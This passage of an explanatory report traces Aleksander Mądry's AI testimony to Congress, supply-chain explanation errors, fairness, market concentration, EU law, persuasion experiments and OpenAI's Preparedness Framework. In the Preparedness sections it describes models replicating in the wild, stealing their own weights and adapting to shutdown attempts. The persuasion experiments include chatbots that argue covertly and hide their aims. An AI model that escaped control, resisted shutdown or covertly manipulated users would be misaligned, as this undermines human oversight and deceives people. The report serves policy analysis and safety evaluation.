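The first case study returns to the hiring tool and to laws that require an employer to explain its decisions. The tool's developer can examine its own model but not its suppliers' models, so it has to combine the suppliers' explanations with its own.

The paper uses a common type of explanation called locally linear. A program makes small changes to an applicant's details, measures how the score changes, and assigns each detail a weight. Developers combine the weights by multiplying them. If a supplier's résumé score rises by two points for each year of experience, and the final score rises by three points for each résumé point, a year of experience adds six points to the final score. But every weight is an estimate, and multiplying estimates compounds their errors.

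For a chain of d models in a line, the paper proves that

E₁ ≤ C^(d−1) · E_d + K · (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

where E_d is the expected squared error of the explanation from the most upstream model, E₁ is the error in the explanation that reaches the applicant, and C and K are constants. The limit on the error can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the chain. The authors also give a case in which the error equals this limit, so no tighter formula would hold in general.

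The error's growth depends on C, which combines how strongly each model passes on changes in its input with how noisy each explanation is. If C is below 1, the error does not grow exponentially. Even exponential growth can be slow. Suppose every model passes its input along unchanged and each estimate of a weight is off by a typical 10%, independently of the others. The combined estimate is then off by about 23% after five models and 32% after ten. An error of that size could mislead an applicant about which of two similar factors counted for more, but the explanation would still have some value.

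The experiments used small neural networks and artificial data with 12 features per applicant. Hopkins and colleagues varied the length of the chain and the number of suppliers at each level, ran 50 trials, and compared explanations for 100 cases in each. They calculated one explanation with access to the whole system and another by combining the suppliers' explanations. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as chains became longer or wider. Rejected applicants who followed the combined explanation also had to change more about themselves to reverse the decision than those who followed the whole-system explanation. The paper plots these results but does not give the numbers in its text.

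The size of the effect in a real product is uncertain. The researchers based each explanation on 50 or 100 queries to a model, though they say hundreds or thousands are usual, so their explanations may have been noisier than a careful company's. They also didn't test language models. Cost is part of the difficulty, because a developer could query its suppliers' models directly if it were willing to pay far more. The researchers suggest that policymakers either keep chains short or require suppliers' explanations to be more accurate as chains grow. Regulators could also require suppliers to give customers the access needed to test the whole system.

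### Upstream fairness and its costs

The second case study is about what happens to a product when the developer of its base model has tried to make that model fair. The researchers used Waterbirds, a set of images that a model must sort into water birds and land birds. Water birds usually appear in front of water, so a model can classify them by the background instead of the bird. The background stands in for a trait such as race or sex, which should not affect the answer.

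Hopkins and colleagues trained base models with penalties for unfairness, at strengths from 0 (no penalty) to 25.6, and then fine-tuned each one with penalties over the same range. They used three definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the model to give each answer equally often for both groups, and the other two require it to make certain errors equally often for both. They report in the longer version of the paper that they repeated the base training with 20 random seeds. In all, they trained more than 10,000 models.

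The stronger the upstream penalty, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model had to give up to reach a given level of fairness. The definition of fairness chosen upstream also affected this trade-off more than the one chosen downstream. Yet the downstream developer could undo the upstream fairness entirely. The theorem behind the experiment shows how both can be true:

(ε_v / ε_p) · C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v · C₆

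Here ε_p and ε_v measure how much the outputs of the base model and the product depend on the protected trait, and η_v measures how much the product depends on a second trait that its developer wants it to ignore. ‖r‖ is the size of the weights the developer sets in fine-tuning, and C₅ and C₆ are terms that depend on the models. To undo the upstream fairness, the developer has to raise ε_v, which requires a larger ‖r‖, but keeping η_v small limits ‖r‖, so at some point the developer can't do both.

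This result complicates the testimony, in which Mądry expected downstream tools to inherit an upstream flaw. A developer may be able to remove a property it knows about, though with some loss elsewhere, and a regulator who makes a base model fair has not ensured that the products built on it are fair. In both the theorem and the experiment, however, the downstream developer could adjust only the last layer of the model, and a developer that could retrain more of it would have more freedom. The paper also rejects the view that upstream fairness is a mistake, since a base model trained without regard to fairness constrains its users as well.

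### How few companies supply base models

Mądry told Congress that "only very few companies" would be able to compete in supplying base models. He was largely right about the frontier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of American firms making the most advanced systems at five to ten, at costs of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Narechania (2025), in *The AI Technology Stack*, attributed the concentration to a few firms' control of training data and computing power.

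The broadest recent evidence comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). Sarah Cen was also one of Mądry's co-authors on the essays and the 2025 paper. She and her colleagues began with 36 model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships these described. Their results cover about 9,700 organizations. The table gives their figures for established ties between companies. Its last column shows how many companies of equal size would produce the same concentration.

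| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Share of ties held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

These figures count documented relationships, not sales, so a small trial can count as much as a huge contract. Cen and colleagues think revenue figures would probably show more concentration. Their starting list also makes the 36 providers prominent by design. They conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share held by the top tenth has generally risen since the end of 2023, but so has the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same level of concentration, which should fall as a market concentrates. The table does suggest that Mądry began his chain one step too late, because chips and computing are more concentrated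 than models, and both his testimony and the 2025 paper placed the base model and its data at the top.

His forecast has been less accurate about the choices open to downstream companies, because anyone can download and run open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A model three months behind is usually good enough for a company that wants to screen résumés.

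American companies are using Chinese open weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) described a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as adopters. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

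Open weights solve some of the problems Mądry raised. A supplier can't withdraw or silently alter a model that its customer has already downloaded, and the customer can examine the whole model when it needs to explain a decision. Open weights don't solve shared flaws, because a defect in a popular free model spreads as widely as one in a paid model. The suppliers may also be less independent than they look. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that an American official considered training on the outputs of US models the main reason Chinese developers had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with those developers called it one factor among several.

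### Who is responsible under EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the fullest legal answer so far to the question Mądry left open. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and places most duties on the "provider," the company that puts the finished system on the market under its own name. In the hiring example, the seller of the tool is the provider and must manage risks, check its data and test the system. The employer has lighter duties, such as human oversight and monitoring.

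Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants could take on all of a provider's duties. The developer of a base model has separate duties under Article 53, including giving companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that fine-tunes a base model does not normally take on a base-model developer's duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for this at a third of the computing power used to train the original.

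These rules assign compliance tasks more clearly than blame. A base-model developer can supply all the required documents and still pass on a flaw it doesn't know about, and the seller of the hiring tool must then answer for a model it can't fully inspect. The act requires suppliers and providers to agree in writing on access and assistance, but a small company may have little say in the terms. RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, made the same point about customers who lack the contractual leverage or technical visibility to check their suppliers. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the Oxford cybersecurity center GCSCC, also warned of potential accountability gaps as these chains become more opaque. Many free models, but not the most powerful ones, are exempt from the documentation duty.

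The act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, which the employer, the company furthest from the base model, must provide. The first case study suggests that these explanations will be least reliable where the chain is longest. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027.

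Separate rules govern compensation. The Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, covering products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. It covers harms such as injury and damage to property, but discrimination alone is not enough for a claim. The graduate of the unlucky high school would have to rely on national discrimination law, under which the employer is the most obvious party for her to sue. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) considers what remedies people in her position should have.

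## From MIT to OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023

Mądry returned to Congress on June 13, 2023, to testify before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Human Rights and the Law. In the first footnote of his written statement, he disclosed that he had "recently started a professional leave from MIT," where he directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning, and was spending it at OpenAI. He added that he was testifying in a personal capacity and as a member of MIT's faculty, not on behalf of OpenAI. The footnote gave no starting date. In late October, Carter reported in *ChatGPT Creator Forms Team to Tackle AI's "Catastrophic Risks"* that Mądry's LinkedIn page showed him full-time at OpenAI for six months. That would put the move near the end of April, less than two months after the House hearing.

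### The June statement

Mądry had surveyed the risks of AI in general in March, and in June he focused on the risk that it might damage how a democracy informs itself and makes decisions. Until then, an online campaign had needed either a message that spread by itself or a lot of people willing to post, phone and write letters. Mądry argued that with generative AI, one person could run the whole campaign through bots that approached each target individually. His example was a bot posing as a Facebook friend, which chats about sports, movies and food and occasionally slips in a political comment or a product endorsement. As far as he knew, all of this was legal.

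He also expected fully automated phishing and blackmail, AI companions attractive enough to be addictive, and a loss of trust in contracts, depositions and video evidence once anyone could fake them. He proposed several remedies:

- Companies would have to label AI-generated content that they show to consumers. He warned that people would stop noticing the labels if they saw them everywhere, as seems to have happened with cookie notices in Europe.
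- AI developers would put watermarks, hidden signals that software can detect, into what their models produce. Other tools would use cryptography to trace a photo or document to its original source. He expected an arms race with people trying to evade the watermarks, and thought the market alone gave companies too little reason to adopt such tools.
- Providers of sufficiently capable AI services would have to identify their customers, watch for suspicious activity and report it to agencies such as the FBI. He took this idea from anti-money-laundering law.
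- The government would promote "AI literacy," so that people learned to notice when they were dealing with AI and to discount content that nobody had verified.

This program was firmer than the one he had given the House in March, when he wanted Congress to question companies before regulating them. The labels and customer checks would have been legal duties for companies like his new employer.

### Testing the warning about persuasion

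Experiments published in 2026 support Mądry's claim that AI can persuade people, but they give less support to his account of how it would do so.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each change against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

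| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later came back to practice against the AI that had beaten them, but they did not improve significantly.

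In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser from a fundraising firm gave 6.6 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

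Mądry had expected personalization to make these campaigns powerful. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages customized to the recipient were not much more persuasive than a generic one. A campaign may therefore need to know less about its targets than he supposed, which would make it cheaper to run.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months.

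In the experiment closest to Mądry's Facebook friend, covert persuasion had very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

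This is good evidence against the scenario, though not a complete test of it. The participants were using a chatbot, not confiding in someone they took for a friend, and the chatbot waited for the subject to come up. An effect of one point could also tip a close election if the covert arguer is a chatbot with a billion users. Mądry wrote mostly about outsiders who misuse AI, while Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that suppliers will gain power because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Mądry's earlier worry about dependence on a few base models suggests the same risk.

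Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that there was no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argued more mildly that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Campaigns reportedly use AI to text with voters, but there is no proof that it changes many votes.

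Mądry's simplest remedy, the label, has become law in Europe. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. A week earlier, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had tested such a label on 1,500 British adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. A persuasive chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that aim.

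The plain label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, knew they were talking to an AI. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reported a similar result from more than 1,500 Americans who read policy messages. A label would tell someone deceived by a fake friend something important, but whoever invented the friend is unlikely to attach one. Mądry acknowledged this when he wrote that the rule would help as long as people obeyed it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) provides some support for his proposal for public education.

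### The Preparedness team

On October 26, 2023, days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness with Mądry as its head. The team would test frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or beyond the most capable level of the day, for their potential to cause catastrophes. OpenAI listed four areas of risk:

- individualized persuasion
- cybersecurity
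- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running without human help

The team would also write a Risk-Informed Development Policy, which OpenAI published as the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic already had a similar document, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In an update for the summit, OpenAI (2023) explained that it avoided the word "scaling" because a better algorithm can make a model much more capable without making it bigger. Preparedness would work alongside two existing groups. Safety Systems dealt with models already in use, and Superalignment studied how to control AI much smarter than people.

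OpenAI launched a public challenge alongside the announcement. Entrants had to imagine being malicious users with unrestricted access to OpenAI's models and describe the most unusual catastrophe they could plausibly cause. OpenAI received hundreds of entries and gave ten winners $25,000 each in credits for its models. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country and tampering with patients' medication doses. About 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, the subject of Mądry's June testimony.

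In December, Mądry set out three principles for the team's work in a statement for one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023). The team would rely on facts and science, moving the discussion of catastrophic risk from "hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions." It would work on safeguards before they were needed. It would also weigh AI's benefits along with its risks, on behalf of humanity as a whole.

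The December statement contains no proposals for Congress, such as labels, watermark mandates or customer checks. The commitments it describes are ones OpenAI had made to itself.

### From test results to limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out on December 18. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The procedure had five steps:

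1. The Preparedness team tested a model in each risk area without its safeguards, using prompts or extra training designed to bring out the worst it could do. It repeated the tests during training, including whenever the effective computing power more than doubled.
2. The team compared the results with written definitions and rated the model low, medium, high or critical in each area. This was the pre-mitigation score.
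3. Engineers added safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and the team tested it again to get a post-mitigation score.
4. OpenAI could release the model only if its post-mitigation scores were medium or lower. It could continue developing the model only if they were high or lower, apart from work to make it safer.
5. If any pre-mitigation score was high or critical, OpenAI also had to tighten security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without safeguards.

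For persuasion, a model rated low if it was about as convincing as a poor article, and medium if it matched typical human writing or a conversation with an ordinary person. High meant it matched a "country-wide change agent," and critical meant it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested beat skilled humans, so they were at least medium. It is hard to say whether they were high, because OpenAI did not specify how to measure a country-wide change agent. A sample scorecard, with invented results, included a test of whether long conversations with a digital "friend" changed people's political beliefs. This test closely resembles the example Mądry had given the Senate.

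OpenAI worked through an example in which a model poses a high persuasion risk. The Preparedness team reports the risk score, and the chair of an internal Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. OpenAI then holds back the model and secures it against theft by groups such as foreign disinformation operations. The team and the advisory group agree on safeguards, the company's leadership approves them, and the board of directors does not object. OpenAI releases the model after further tests and an outside audit confirm that the risk has fallen to medium.

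Mądry's team could measure and recommend, but it could not stop a release. That decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. Leadership also appointed the advisory group and could act without it, and only the board could overrule leadership's decisions. In the framework, OpenAI promised audits by independent third parties, at intervals set by the advisory group or when leadership or the board asked for one.

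Early readers welcomed the Preparedness Framework but saw weaknesses in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, wrote that the framework exceeded his expectations but was vague in places, set the critical thresholds too high and relied on OpenAI to honor its spirit. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for a stronger commitment to outside evaluation. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

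### A change of emphasis

In March 2023 Mądry told the House that he was not too worried about a "Terminator-style scenario." By the end of the year, his team was watching for a fairly similar danger. A model reached the critical level for autonomy if it could survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction, steal its own weights, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI warned that a model able to replicate like this might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

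The two positions are compatible, since a person can think a disaster unlikely and still want to test for it. The December principle of replacing hypothetical scenarios with measurements suits skeptics and believers alike. But Mądry's emphasis did change, from harms already visible on social media to harms that no model had yet caused. He did not explain the change in either Senate statement, and no later explanation is known. Persuasion is the clearest link between the two periods, since he warned about it in June and his team began tracking it in October.

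### Advising Congress from inside a company

An AI company may benefit when its employee advises lawmakers on AI. The employee may favor rules that the company can meet more easily than its competitors, or leave out subjects that would embarrass it. No published criticism of Mądry's dual role is known, so the concern is based on his position and what he said.

Mądry's June statement gives some reason to trust him, because he disclosed the job on the first page and proposed duties that would have cost OpenAI money. But customer checks are far easier for a company that sells access to its models than for one that lets anyone download them, so the rule might also have helped OpenAI against open-weight competitors. He did not repeat his March warning about dependence on a few base models, of which OpenAI's were the best known, but this proves little because he had said he would discuss only one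 issue.

The case for hearing from insiders is that they know things others can't easily find out. Outsiders tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but only because OpenAI gave them access. In March Mądry had wanted the government to ask companies what they were doing and how anyone would know if they met their aims. In December he could answer those questions for OpenAI. Disclosure also helped, because a senator who knew where he worked could give his advice less weight.

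However, lawmakers can't learn from a disclosure what a witness has left out, and expertise doesn't help them much if they have no way to check it. By December his role was clear, because he was speaking as an OpenAI executive. The larger difficulty was that the safeguards he described were based on a framework that OpenAI had written, would apply itself and could change.

### After 2023

Mądry led Preparedness for less than a year. Press reports in July 2024 said that OpenAI had moved him to a job focused on AI reasoning, though accounts differ on the exact date. A year earlier he had told the Senate that AI "merely mimics reasoning—at least as of now." His paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models followed in 2025. His departure from OpenAI was announced in May 2026.

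Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team after Mądry, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of Preparedness. It is unclear whether Scandinaro still leads the team. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company put safety and research under one vice president and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

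OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. The second version of the *Preparedness Framework* has only two capability levels, high and critical. OpenAI may release a model with a high capability once safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk, while a critical capability also requires safeguards during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. The advisory group reviews both and makes a recommendation, but leadership still decides. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

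OpenAI made autonomous replication a subject for research instead of a tracked category, but kept tracking AI's ability to improve itself. It dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would instead address it through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fourteen months later, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI could out-persuade champion debaters, but nobody has yet shown AI persuasion causing harm on the scale the framework calls catastrophic.
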